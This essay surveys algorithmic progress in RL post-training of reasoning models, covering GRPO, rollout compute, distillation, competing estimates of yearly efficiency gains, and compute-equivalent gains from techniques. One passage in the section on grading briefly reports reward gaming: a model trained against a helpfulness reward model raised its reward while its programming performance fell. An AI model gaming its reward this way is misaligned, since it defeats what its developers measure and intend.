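# Prospects for algorithmic progress in reinforcement learning and post-training of reasoning models

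## What post-training is and how its efficiency is measured

Post-training is the training a language model receives after pre-training, the first and usually largest stage. It covers fine-tuning on worked examples, reinforcement learning (RL) and distillation. Since late 2024 developers have used it to make reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer, and much of the recent improvement in language models has come from this stage. Any forecast of AI progress therefore depends heavily on how fast post-training is improving. That rate is hard to measure, partly because people use "efficiency" for at least three different quantities.

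### From text predictor to reasoning model

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose adjustable numbers, the weights, determine what text it produces. In pre-training, developers feed it a huge corpus cut into tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjust the weights so that it predicts each next token slightly better. This produces a base model, which is trained on a great deal of mathematics and code but only continues text. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 with an unusually full account of its training. R1 started from a base model with 671 billion weights, pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that this base model solved 15.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American high-school mathematics competition, before any post-training.

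The traditional next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers continue next-token training on questions paired with good answers. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) describes fine-tuning an earlier and much smaller DeepSeek model on 776,000 mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions. Supervised fine-tuning takes little compute and is predictable. But the model imitates the answers it is given, and written solutions tend to leave out the checking and backtracking that went into finding them.

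In RL the model generates its own answers, a grader scores each one, and the training procedure makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This requires a way to grade answers, but no human-written solutions. *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture from Lambert's course on post-training, contrasts two kinds of grading. There is no definitive explanation of opportunity cost, so a second model trained on human preferences has to score the answer. A program can grade a function that returns Fibonacci numbers by checking that the tenth is 55. The second kind of score is called a verifiable reward, and it made reasoning models practical. Preference scores are easier to game. When DeepSeek trained against its helpfulness model, the reward kept rising while performance on competitive programming fell. DeepSeek restricted such rewards to the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's final RL stage.

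Actual pipelines are more complicated than pre-training followed by fine-tuning and then RL. DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, by running RL directly on the base model, because it hypothesized that human solutions would narrow the model's exploration. R1-Zero reasoned well, but its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed Chinese and English. To make R1, DeepSeek fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand readable examples, ran RL, fine-tuned again on about 800,000 samples, and ran RL a second time.

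### One step of reinforcement learning

Lambert uses the toy problem of finding the sum of all primes below 20, which is 77. Suppose the current model generates eight rollouts, which are complete answers with their reasoning. They differ because the model samples each token at random from its predicted probabilities. Three rollouts reach 77. Of the others, one might have counted 1 as a prime and reached 78, and another might have left out 2 and reached 75. The grader checks only the final number and gives 1 for 77 and 0 for anything else.

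GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the algorithm that DeepSeek introduced in DeepSeekMath and used again for R1, turns these scores into "advantages" by comparing each rollout with its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_8)}$$

The mean here is 3/8 = 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 ≈ +1.29, and each wrong one gets −0.77. The update changes the weights to make the tokens of the three correct rollouts more probable and those of the five wrong ones less probable, with each rollout's contribution scaled by its advantage. If only one rollout had been correct, its advantage would have been +2.65, so a correct rollout has more influence on the update when correct rollouts are rare.

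Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If a rollout adds seven primes correctly but gets the eighth wrong, the update lowers the probability of all its tokens, including the correct steps. A lucky guess likewise raises the probability of every token in its rollout. The method relies on a very large number of rollouts to average out such errors.

GRPO also uses two methods to limit how far training moves the model. Clipping removes any gain from making a token from a correct rollout more probable once its probability has risen by a set factor since sampling. A separate penalty discourages drift from a reference copy of the model, which DeepSeek refreshed every 400 steps. Developers tune both by trial, and their choices affect the result. DeepSeek reports that a low clipping limit hurt R1's performance and a high one risked instability, and Lambert notes that many later recipes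 for mathematics dropped the drift penalty.

GRPO replaced PPO (proximal policy optimization), which trains a second model, usually about as large as the first, to predict how well an answer will turn out. GRPO uses the group average instead, which saves that model's memory and compute. In DeepSeek's own comparison on a 16-billion-weight model, PPO at its usual settings did considerably worse than GRPO, but it came close after the team retuned a single parameter. At least in that test, GRPO mostly saved compute and tuning effort, and hardly raised the score that a careful team could reach.

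Each step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions, with 16 rollouts per question. Over 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million rollouts, its AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

A group can also provide no training signal. If all eight rollouts are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the compute used to generate them is wasted. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) call such groups degenerate in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey of 80 methods for reducing this kind of waste. Degenerate groups are common on hard problems. If the model solves a problem one time in twenty, all eight rollouts will fail about 66% of the time (0.95 to the eighth power), and all sixteen in a larger group will fail about 44% of the time. Many recipes therefore include a test beforehand to select problems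 that the model solves in roughly 20% to 80% of attempts.

### Why generating answers takes most of the compute

Pre-training uses text that already exists, so the hardware can process all the tokens of a passage in parallel. In RL the model has to write the text first, one token at a time, with a full pass through the network for each. Reading the weights from memory is usually the bottleneck, so much of the chips' arithmetic capacity sits unused. The rollouts also go stale, because each update changes the model and the next step needs answers from the updated version.

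When the update has to wait for the whole batch, the slowest rollout also determines how long generation takes, and reasoning models write some very long ones. The share of time spent on generation therefore rises with answer length. Gholipour and colleagues measured 49% of step time on a workload with fairly short answers and 58% on a version with longer reasoning. *History Rhymes* (2025) reports 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model with a limit of 16,000 tokens per answer, and more than 95% at 32,000 tokens or above. *SortedRL* (2026) reports that one round of generation typically takes 15 to 20 minutes for a 32-billion-weight model.

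These are shares of time, which include chips standing idle. A comparison of compute comes from *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open family of models. For the 7-billion-weight version the developers assigned seven machines to generation and two to updating, and the updating machines spent about three quarters of their time waiting for data, which makes generation about 14 times as expensive. They give about 5 times for the 32-billion version. (Their machine counts, 20 against 8, would imply 10 at the same idle rate, so the figures are rough.)

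A good deal of progress in RL can therefore come from engineering unrelated to what the model learns, such as better scheduling, faster decoding, and generating samples while the model is being updated.

### Distillation and inference scaling

Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. DeepSeek fine-tuned six existing open models, ranging from 1.5 billion to 70 billion weights, on the 800,000 samples it had assembled for R1, most of which were R1's own correct reasoning on problems with checkable answers. It did not apply RL to the students. In another variant, the student learns to match the probabilities that the teacher assigns to each possible next token, which gives it a signal at every token instead of one score per answer. Lambert describes Alibaba's smaller Qwen 3 models as using the first method and then the second. The reduction in compute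 can look enormous because the usual accounting leaves out the teacher. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, cites the early case of DistilBERT in a newsletter post on software progress. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute.

Inference scaling uses more compute on each question, through longer reasoning or more attempts, without changing the weights. In the eight rollouts above, the chance that one attempt is right (Pass@1) is 3/8, or 37.5%, and the chance that at least one of four attempts drawn from those eight is right (Pass@4) is 93%. The extra attempts help only if there is a way to pick out the correct one. Majority voting works if the wrong answers are scattered, but fails if all five are 78. For R1-Zero, voting raised the AIME score from 77.9% to 86.7%, but compute per question grows in proportion to the number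 of votes.

Training and inference are also not cleanly separate, because some of the gain from RL comes from the model using more compute on every question. R1-Zero's answers grew steadily longer during RL, and when DeepSeek doubled the length limit late in the run, both length and score jumped.

### Three meanings of efficiency

The usual definition of training efficiency is the compute needed to reach a fixed score. A technique that reaches the same score with half the compute is a twofold gain, and Epoch AI's post multiplies such factors by the actual compute to get "effective compute". A compute-equivalent gain uses the same idea but is measured in pre-training compute. Gholipour and colleagues write C(Q\*) for the compute at which a training strategy first reaches quality Q\*, and point out that a strategy that never reaches Q\* is not efficient, however little compute it uses.

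That number is one of three that people report under similar names. The others are the best score a developer can reach with a fixed training budget and the compute needed for each answer once the model is in use. To see how they differ, suppose a reference recipe scores 60 after 1,000 units of training compute and gains 5 points each time training compute doubles.

| | Training compute to score 60 | Score with 1,000 units | Cost per answer |
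|---|---|---|---|
| Reference recipe | 1,000 | 60 | 1 |
| Better filtering of training problems | 500 | 65 | 1 |
| Reference recipe, vote over eight answers | 500 | 65 | 8 |
| Small student of the reference model | 20 | 60 | 0.1 |

Filtering and voting have the same values in the first two columns and differ only in compute per answer. The student appears to be a fiftyfold improvement in the first column and a tenfold improvement in the last, but the best available score has not risen, assuming a student does no better than its teacher. The fiftyfold gain also disappears when the teacher's training is included, because the total is then 1,020 units, compared with 1,000 for the teacher alone.

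Published rates of progress mix up these quantities. The online essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates that costs halve every six to eight months. It argues that their apparent agreement is a coincidence, because two concern training, while the third concerns the price of running models and mostly reflects distillation into smaller ones.

Even within one column, the measured gain depends on the unit. For GRESO, a method that skips problems unlikely to teach the model anything, the survey lists 3.35 times fewer rollouts, 2.4 times faster generation and 2.0 times faster training overall. The gain also depends on the test. DeepSeek began R1's pipeline by fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples. The resulting intermediate model scored far higher than R1-Zero on a standard test of instruction following (71.7% against 46.6%) but far lower on AIME (59.0%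 against 77.9%). The RL that followed raised the AIME score to 74.0% and barely changed the instruction-following score, which was 72.0%.

### The question and the answers in play

Pre-training provides a rough benchmark, since the compute needed to reach a given level of performance fell by about a factor of three a year between 2012 and 2023. Will post-training improve at that pace or faster, and will the improvement last?

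Post-training efficiency may be improving at least as fast as pre-training efficiency. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the compute needed to match existing models fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year from 2023 to 2025, with post-training included. An Epoch AI post gives a rough guess of 10 times a year for all training, with a range from 2 to 50. Neither figure isolates post-training, and according to the Epoch post, developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to work out a trend.

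A second answer is that the gains are large because RL started with so little compute. DeepSeek later put the compute for R1's RL and its fine-tuning data at 147,000 GPU-hours, or $294,000, which is about 5% of the roughly $6 million spent on pre-training the base model. In a 2025 post on how far reasoning training can scale, Epoch AI noted that OpenAI had used ten times as much training compute for o3 as for o1, released four months earlier. Growth at this rate would bring RL up to the size of the largest training runs within about a year. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was then growing about fourfold a year. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, made a similar point in January 2025, calling the moment a "crossover point" at which modest spending bought huge gains. On this view, much of the progress in 2025 came from increasing RL spending from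 a low base, and progress should slow once RL reaches the scale of the largest training runs.

The third answer is that some of this progress may not be algorithmic. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argues that a large fraction of it comes from better training data. He counts RL with verifiable rewards as the main real exception, but adds that it also depends heavily on its datasets. Increased compute may explain some of the progress too. Based on its experiments, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's pre-training gains to a few innovations whose benefit grows with the size of the training run, so part of the measured progress came from bigger runs. Epoch AI's author finds both explanations plausible but leans towards data for the most recent gains, because models have improved over the past year without much growth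 in training compute.

The three answers can each be partly true, but their implications differ most clearly for a developer whose compute stops growing. If post-training algorithms are improving quickly by themselves, the developer's models should keep getting better at close to the same rate. If the gains came from a growing RL budget, they should fade. If they came from data, the pace will depend on how many good new problems the developer can find, buy or generate.

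## Rates estimated from released models

The figure of roughly three times a year for pre-training comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI analysed 231 models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14 months), a gain of 2.8 times a year (1.8 to 5.3). Ho and others have since estimated rates for recent models, whose performance depends much more on post-training, and their central estimates range from 3 to 60 times a year.

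The 2024 paper measures performance by perplexity, which depends on the probability a model gives to the actual next token in a text. Pre-training improves perplexity directly. RL rewards correct answers, so a model can learn to solve competition problems while its perplexity hardly changes. The threefold rate therefore leaves out post-training, as the paper acknowledges.

They also had to separate the effects of better algorithms and larger size, because later models had both. They fitted dozens of equations relating performance to size and date, which gave a wide range of rates. In a February 2026 post for Epoch AI, Ho gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year for the same study, recalculated on updated data.

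### Lines through the cheapest models

The most direct method, which needs no such equation, is to choose a benchmark score, find each model that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and plot those models' compute against their release dates. The slope of a line fitted to the points gives the rate of progress.

Aaron Scher used this method for models from 2023 to 2025 in MIRI's December 2025 post. He took training compute from Epoch AI's database and scores from Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, then drew a separate line for every fifth point on the index. Two Alibaba models illustrate the kind of change these lines track. Qwen3-30B-A3B took roughly a tenth of the training compute of Qwen2.5-72B, which came out about seven and a half months earlier, and beats it with reasoning mode on. A tenfold fall in that time is equivalent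 to about fortyfold a year.

The slopes ranged from 2 times a year at one score to 30,000 at another, with a median of 16. Scher's average, weighted toward the scores he trusted most, was 57, which he rounds to 60. The rate of 30,000 was for an index score of 45. Grok 3, which xAI trained with a very large amount of compute, was the first model in the data to reach that score, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less. Training algorithms did not improve tenfold in that week. Scher reports that the line stays very steep without Grok 3, and that the fast rates generally remain when any one model is left out. The method is still fragile. Ho points out that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 with similar performance and about a fifth of the compute, which is an annual rate of 5^12, or about 244 million.

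Scher's figure is for catch-up progress, and he warns that the rate at the frontier may differ. Catching up is easier in some ways because developers can train on a stronger model's outputs, and he deliberately keeps such distilled models in his data. Later models have also had more chance to be tuned to the benchmarks. After considering other work, he estimates an overall rate of a factor of 20 per year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

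Scher also scored reasoning models at their highest effort setting, so some of the compute apparently saved in training is instead used to answer each question. The smaller Qwen model is the more expensive of the two to run, because it costs about as much per token and writes many more tokens. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and another 10 to 20 times as many with extended reasoning switched on.

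### A statistical model of compute, capability and date

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here k is how much capability increases with extra compute, and b is the quality of the model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k).

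Estimating k requires a family of models that differ only in compute. The researchers had enough data on three such families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, all from Meta and with four models each. Their average k was 0.168. Among models at the capability frontier, excluding distilled ones, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, per year.

The result depends heavily on k, because the less capability extra compute adds, the more of the improvement better software has to explain. Llama 2 alone implies a rate of 4× a year and Llama 3.1 implies 20×, and the researchers do not know why Llama 3.1 differs. Their full range is 1× to 50×. The central estimate rose to 9× when they followed the models with the highest b instead of the most capable ones. Drawing lines through the cheapest models gave a median of about 10×, which they considered less reliable.

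Under the same equation, a developer whose compute stopped growing would still gain about 0.3 units of capability a year from better software. That is a little over half the frontier's current pace of 0.55 units a year. The 0.3 estimate has a range of 0.1 to 0.5, so the share could be anywhere from about a fifth to nine tenths.

Ho and colleagues also tested for a break in the rate of progress, and found that frontier capability grew by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 after. Reasoning models may not be the cause, because the break comes several months before the first of them, although every model that set a new high after October 2024 was one. The break may also be a false positive, since the test detected one in 38% of simulated histories that had none.

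Ho's February post also lists a statistical estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), who arrive at 3 times a year.

| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Range | Post-training gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Statistical model | 3 | 1.5–64 (95%, updated data) | Excluded |
| MIRI, 2025 | Lines through cheapest models | 16 (median), 60 (weighted average) | 2–200 (80%, around an overall guess of 20) | Partly included |
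| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Statistical model | 6 | 1–50 (across three model families) | Partly included |
| Same paper, secondary method | Lines through cheapest models | 10 | 2–400 | Partly included |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | 3 | 2–40 (95%) | Partly included |

These estimates are less independent than they look in the table. Ho led two of the papers, and Scher's compute figures come from the organisation where Ho works. Whitfill has also criticised one of Ho's papers for assuming that software quality at a given date is the same at every company. Ho accepts that this is false and that correcting it could lower the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. The differences between companies can be large. According to a reader's comment on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Gopher, which DeepMind trained in 2021, used about a tenth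 of the compute of two open model families from 2023 to reach the same score on a common-sense benchmark.

### The missing RL compute

Epoch AI's database mostly records pre-training compute, because developers rarely publish how much compute they use for RL. Suppose an older model used 10 units of pre-training compute, and a newer model reaches the same score with 1 unit of pre-training compute and 1 unit of undisclosed RL compute. The database would record only 1 unit for the newer model, so the measured gain would be tenfold, while the true gain is fivefold.

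The error from leaving out post-training compute grows with the ratio of post-training to pre-training compute. For DeepSeek's R1, where post-training added about 5%, a true 9.5-fold gain would be measured as 10-fold. Scher left post-training out because he judged that it took less than 10% of pre-training compute for the great majority of his models, though he names Grok 4 as an exception. As developers move more of their budgets to RL, this omission will inflate the measured rate by more each year, even if their methods do not improve.

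Full disclosure would correct the total but would not show how much of the fivefold gain came from post-training. Separating the two sources of progress requires knowing how much compute the new pre-training recipe would need to match the older model without RL. If it needed 4 units, better pre-training would account for a 2.5-fold gain (from 10 units to 4) and RL for a twofold gain (from 4 to 2). Estimating that compute requires scores for base models trained at several sizes with the new recipe, which few developers release.

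*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates how high the best post-trained models score on each benchmark at a given amount of pre-training compute, and checks whether a curve fitted to earlier generations still predicts later ones. A curve that levels off as compute grows fits the data well. If later models score above the old curve, something after pre-training has improved, but that could be a better recipe or simply a larger RL budget.

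Ho knows of one main estimate of the yearly rate of progress from post-training alone, which is 3× per year. It comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Anthropic calls the estimate informal and gives no reasoning for it.

### Gains that grow with scale

Epoch AI's rate of three times a year implies that pre-training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the inventions responsible. They took a small model, changed one component at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together reduced it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying the separate results would predict 21.7, so gains measured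 one at a time overstate the combined effect. Even after adding published estimates for changes they could not test, the researchers could account for a gain of less than 100 times at small scale.

They attribute most of the rest to changes that help more as training runs get bigger. The largest is the move from the LSTM, a network that reads text one token at a time, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Their LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as their Transformer to reach an easy performance target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to 2023 budgets gives a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to how developers split extra compute between a larger model and more training text, contributes another factor of 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total gain the researchers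 can reconstruct, which is a factor of 3,360, or 2.1 per year.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes imagines that developers switched to Transformers in 2018 and then invented nothing until 2025, while the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew tenfold because training runs grew. Epoch AI's method would still record a tenfold algorithmic gain over those seven years, or about 39% a year. The estimated rate also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues compare a series of ever larger Transformers that use only part of the network for each token with two older designs. The series improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers.

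Gundlach and colleagues exclude RL from their study but suggest that it may have scale-dependent effects of its own. If so, a fast measured rate for post-training in 2024 and 2025 would partly reflect the growth of RL budgets.

The main weakness of the argument is how far it extrapolates. Ho notes that the experiments used at most about 10^18 arithmetic operations, while the conclusions concern training runs of up to 10^23. The version he discusses put the total gain above 20,000 times at 10^23 operations, and the revised version gives 3,360 times at 1.3 × 10^22. The finding that two changes dominate is more robust, since it holds when the estimated difference in scaling between LSTMs and Transformers is made 25% larger or smaller.

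Gundlach's March 2026 post, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, measures progress directly at small scale. It uses the records of a public contest to train a model of about GPT-2's size to a fixed level of performance as fast as possible on eight chips. With the data and model size held constant, he estimates a gain of 1.6 times a year since 2019, or about 2.2 with a rough allowance for better data. Contestants over-optimise for the contest, and some of their tricks do not carry over to larger models. The contest figures imply a total gain of 6.8 times from 2019 to 2023, while his team's own experiments predict 2.85.

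Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models with a published recipe and a public data set from each year between 2019 and 2025, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. They found a gain of 1.57 times a year (1.49 to 1.65), with data contributing more than model design. That compounds to about 15 times over six years. Here too the combined gain is much smaller than the product of the separate estimates for data (12.0) and model design (3.7), which is 44. They expect their rate to be lower than Epoch AI's because their largest runs used only 10^19 operations, too few for many scale-dependent improvements to show.

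### Byrnes's objection and the replies

Byrnes concludes that, apart from the Transformer itself, better learning algorithms have made training less than ten times as efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes Epoch AI's threefold annual rate largely to the scale effect. He also rejects Amodei's guess of about four times a year, because a rate near that would compound to a gain of thousands of times over seven years. He suspects that Amodei's figure includes some double counting. If a company buys more chips, its utilisation may drop from 60% to 40% until its engineers restore it to 60%. The company could call this a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but the larger chip count already includes it.

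As a check, he looked at nanochat, an open project that matches GPT-2 for about $73, compared with the roughly $43,000 OpenAI spent in 2019. He splits the 600-fold cost reduction into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for better data. The split is his guess, chosen to show that the total can fit his account, and he says he has never trained a language model.

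Several readers disagreed. One listed more than a dozen features of recent DeepSeek and Moonshot models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, including an optimiser that the reader thought gave about a twofold gain. In response, Byrnes raised his estimate from 3–5 times to 10 times. A member of Gundlach's team replied that the paper was meant to explain Epoch AI's figure, so its analysis stopped in 2023. Another commenter argued that Epoch AI's data include many post-2018 models of different sizes and dates, which should help separate algorithmic progress from scale, though the two are so closely correlated that the result is noisy.

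Byrnes listed RL for reasoning among the changes that efficiency figures do not capture. A reader objected that RL lets a smaller model match a larger base model, which is an efficiency gain by the usual definition. Byrnes did not dispute the importance of RL, but replied that Epoch AI's figure cannot include it because the figure relies on perplexity. His estimate of 30% a year therefore covers only learning algorithms in pre-training, and a much faster rate for post-training would be consistent with it.

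### Ho's best guess and newer figures

Ho did not calculate his guess of 10 times a year for all training (80% interval 2 to 50) from any one data set, and he says it could easily change. He distrusts the estimates behind it because they rely on few data points and false assumptions about companies' software, RL compute is undisclosed, and gains depend on scale. He also thinks that benchmark scores somewhat overstate progress. A rate of 10 times a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. Ho finds that hard to believe, given how similar the two designs are.

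He still thinks several-fold progress per year is likely, because different methods agree on it and individual cases fit. For example, gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, does much better than GPT-3 on a broad knowledge test after about the same amount of pre-training, and he estimates that this is a 2- to 5-fold gain per year.

No one appears to have replaced these figures since. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, which lists the organisation's work on the subject, shows no newer estimate of the rate up to September 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), from October, pools four older measurements, including the 2024 pre-training rate and a similar one for image recognition (the compute needed halves every 9 months). It treats the agreement between training and inference rates as support for its baseline, while Byrnes considers the agreement a coincidence.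 *The Closing Window* (2026), an August paper on AI governance, cites the range from 3 to 60 times a year when it discusses how quickly a legal limit on training compute would become outdated. After two years at the lowest and highest of those rates, training a model to a given capability would take 1/9 and 1/3,600 of the original compute, respectively.

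## Gains from single techniques expressed as extra training compute

The yearly rates above combine every change that developers made between one model and the next. A compute-equivalent gain measures the effect of a single technique as the extra pre-training compute needed for the same improvement. One example is the estimate that reasoning training was worth roughly ten times more compute.

### How the calculation works

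The calculation needs several models that differ mainly in pre-training compute and have all taken the same benchmark. Scores usually follow an S-curve as compute grows: they rise slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as the questions run out. Converting each score p into its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), straightens the curve:

$$\mathrm{logit}(p) = a + b \log_{10} C$$

Here C is pre-training compute, a sets the height of the line, and b is the number of logits that a tenfold increase in compute adds. If a technique raises the score from p to p\*, the line gives the compute C\* at which an ordinary model would reach p\*. Dividing by the compute actually used gives the gain:

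$$\frac{C^*}{C} = 10^{\,(\mathrm{logit}(p^*) - \mathrm{logit}(p))/b}$$

Suppose b is 1.5, so that each tenfold increase in training compute adds 1.5 logits, and the ordinary model scores 50%, which is a logit of 0. A technique that lifts the score to 77% adds 1.21 logits. That equals 0.81 orders of magnitude, or about 6 times the compute. Lifting the score to 90% adds 2.20 logits, which equals about 29 times the compute.

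Small errors in scores near the top of the scale change the compute estimate a great deal. In this example, a score of 88% is equivalent to 21 times the compute and a score of 92% to 43 times. The estimate also depends on how much scores rise with compute. If a tenfold increase in compute added only 1 logit, the rise from 50% to 90% would be equivalent to 157 times the compute instead of 29. Techniques therefore look most impressive on benchmarks where extra compute raises scores only slightly.

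### The 2023 survey

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) introduced the measure for language models, adapting an idea that other researchers had used for the scaling of RL agents. The paper collected published results for fourteen examples of "post-training enhancements", in five classes, and ran no new experiments. The term is broader than post-training in the usual sense because it includes prompting and scaffolding, which leave the model's weights unchanged. The table gives one example from each class.

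| Class | Example | Gain | One-time compute, as share of pre-training | Compute per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, arithmetic and dates | 0.1% | 1× |
| Prompting | Showing worked examples so that the model reasons step by step | About 9 on several tests | None | 10× |
| Scaffolding | A program that runs the model as an agent and searches over its possible actions (LATS) | Over 10 on a coding test | None | 80× |
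| Choosing solutions | A verifier that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on maths word problems | 0.05% | 200× |
| Data | Fine-tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations (Orca) | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | 1× |

Few of the original papers tested enough model sizes to fit a curve, so Davidson and colleagues usually looked for a small model with the technique that beat a larger model without it. They took the ratio of the two models' training compute as a lower bound on the gain. One such technique is a verifier, a copy of the model fine-tuned to predict whether a solution is correct. A 6-billion-weight model with a verifier beat a 175-billion-weight model without one, and the larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train.

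Where they found no such pair, they drew a straight line through the few scores available. Training a later version of the verifier on human judgements of each step in a solution raised its score by about 8 points. A model with about 200 times the pre-training compute had scored 20 points higher, so they estimated that the gain was equivalent to about 8 times as much pre-training compute (200^(8/20)).

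Most of the gains are equivalent to more than 5 times the training compute, and many to more than 20 times. Epoch AI's summary of the paper, published under the same title, gives a typical range of 5 to 30 times on relevant benchmarks. The one-time compute needed for a technique is typically below 1% of pre-training compute. This figure excludes human labour, such as the 800,000 judgements needed for the step-by-step verifier, which would take over 1,100 hours at five seconds each.

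One of the data techniques resembles RL with verifiable rewards. A model wrote programming puzzles and solutions, an interpreter ran the solutions, and the model trained on those that passed. This used about 0.04% of pre-training compute and improved performance as much as a more than 22-fold increase in training compute would have. In a related experiment, a small model learned from a larger model's solutions. Its score rose from 7.5% to 38.2% when the interpreter filtered out wrong solutions, but only to 21.5% without the filter.

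The estimates are probably too high. When several pairs of models qualified on a benchmark, Davidson and colleagues generally kept the pair with the largest gain. They also suspect that researchers publish comparisons with bigger models mainly when the results make their technique look good. In some model families, the largest model was also trained on too little text for its size, so extra compute appeared to help less than it should have.

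They could check this last problem for step-by-step prompting. The gain of about 9 came from Google's PaLM models, some of which were undertrained. Using data from another company's models, they found gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight data sets. The eighth gave no meaningful estimate because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. These tests involved less mathematics than the PaLM tests, which may explain part of the difference.

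Straight-line estimates can also be far off. For Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on carefully cleaned scientific papers, the method gave a gain equivalent to 5 times the training compute on grade-school maths problems and 1,700 times on harder competition problems. Adding a majority vote raised the second figure to 1.2 million. Davidson and colleagues call some of these values implausibly high and suggest that scores do not grow in a straight line. They have little confidence in any single estimate, but more in the general finding that inexpensive techniques can match a 10- to 100-fold increase in pre-training compute on particular tasks.

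### The gain from reasoning training

The 2023 survey predates reasoning models. Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied the S-curve method to them in an August 2025 post for Epoch AI. They fitted the curve to OpenAI's GPT models and compared GPT-4o with o1, assuming that o1 was GPT-4o plus reasoning training. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level multiple-choice science questions, o1 scored about as well as the curve predicts for GPT-4o with 9 times the pre-training compute. The actual increase in training compute was probably less than 20%.

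Repeating the calculation for other pairs of models and for two mathematics benchmarks gave estimates from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The gain also varied by benchmark for a single model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its longest thinking budget, gained four times as much on a mock AIME competition as on GPQA Diamond.

Few other models could be used, because Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok had too few data points for a curve and Google's Gemini had no compute estimates. DeepSeek's pair has another problem, because R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3, had learned partly from an earlier version of R1. The pairs that Ho and Berg used involve guesswork. For instance, o3 may have started from GPT-4.1 rather than GPT-4o.

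The curve may bias the result downwards. OpenAI's larger GPT models generally came later and had better pre-training methods, so some of the improvement along a curve fitted to them comes from those methods rather than from compute. This makes the curve too steep, so the same rise in score corresponds to less extra compute.

Ho and Berg also found that reasoning models did essentially no better on about 10% of the benchmarks for which they had suitable pairs, and gained more than 5 percentage points on most of the rest. Tests of fiction writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken showed little improvement, plausibly because such answers are harder to check automatically than answers in mathematics. But reasoning models also did better on AidanBench, which measures open-ended creative answers, and outperformed even GPT-4.5, which probably had more training compute. The low share of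 failures may partly reflect the choice of benchmarks, which favour closed questions with checkable answers.

### Training or longer answers

To separate the effect of training from that of longer answers, Ho and Berg used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can run with or without extended thinking. They treated it as Claude 3.5 Sonnet plus reasoning training and calculated the gain in both modes. The gain without extended thinking was roughly half of the total gain on a logarithmic scale. If a tenfold gain were split evenly this way, training would contribute a factor of about 3.2 and longer thinking another factor of 3.2.

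But Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers are longer than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's even without extended thinking. An October 2025 reanalysis of the same data accounts for this by fitting a straight line to Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores against the logarithm of answer length. The distance by which Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls below the line, at its own answer length, is the benefit of training when both models use the same number of tokens. The rest of the improvement comes from longer answers.

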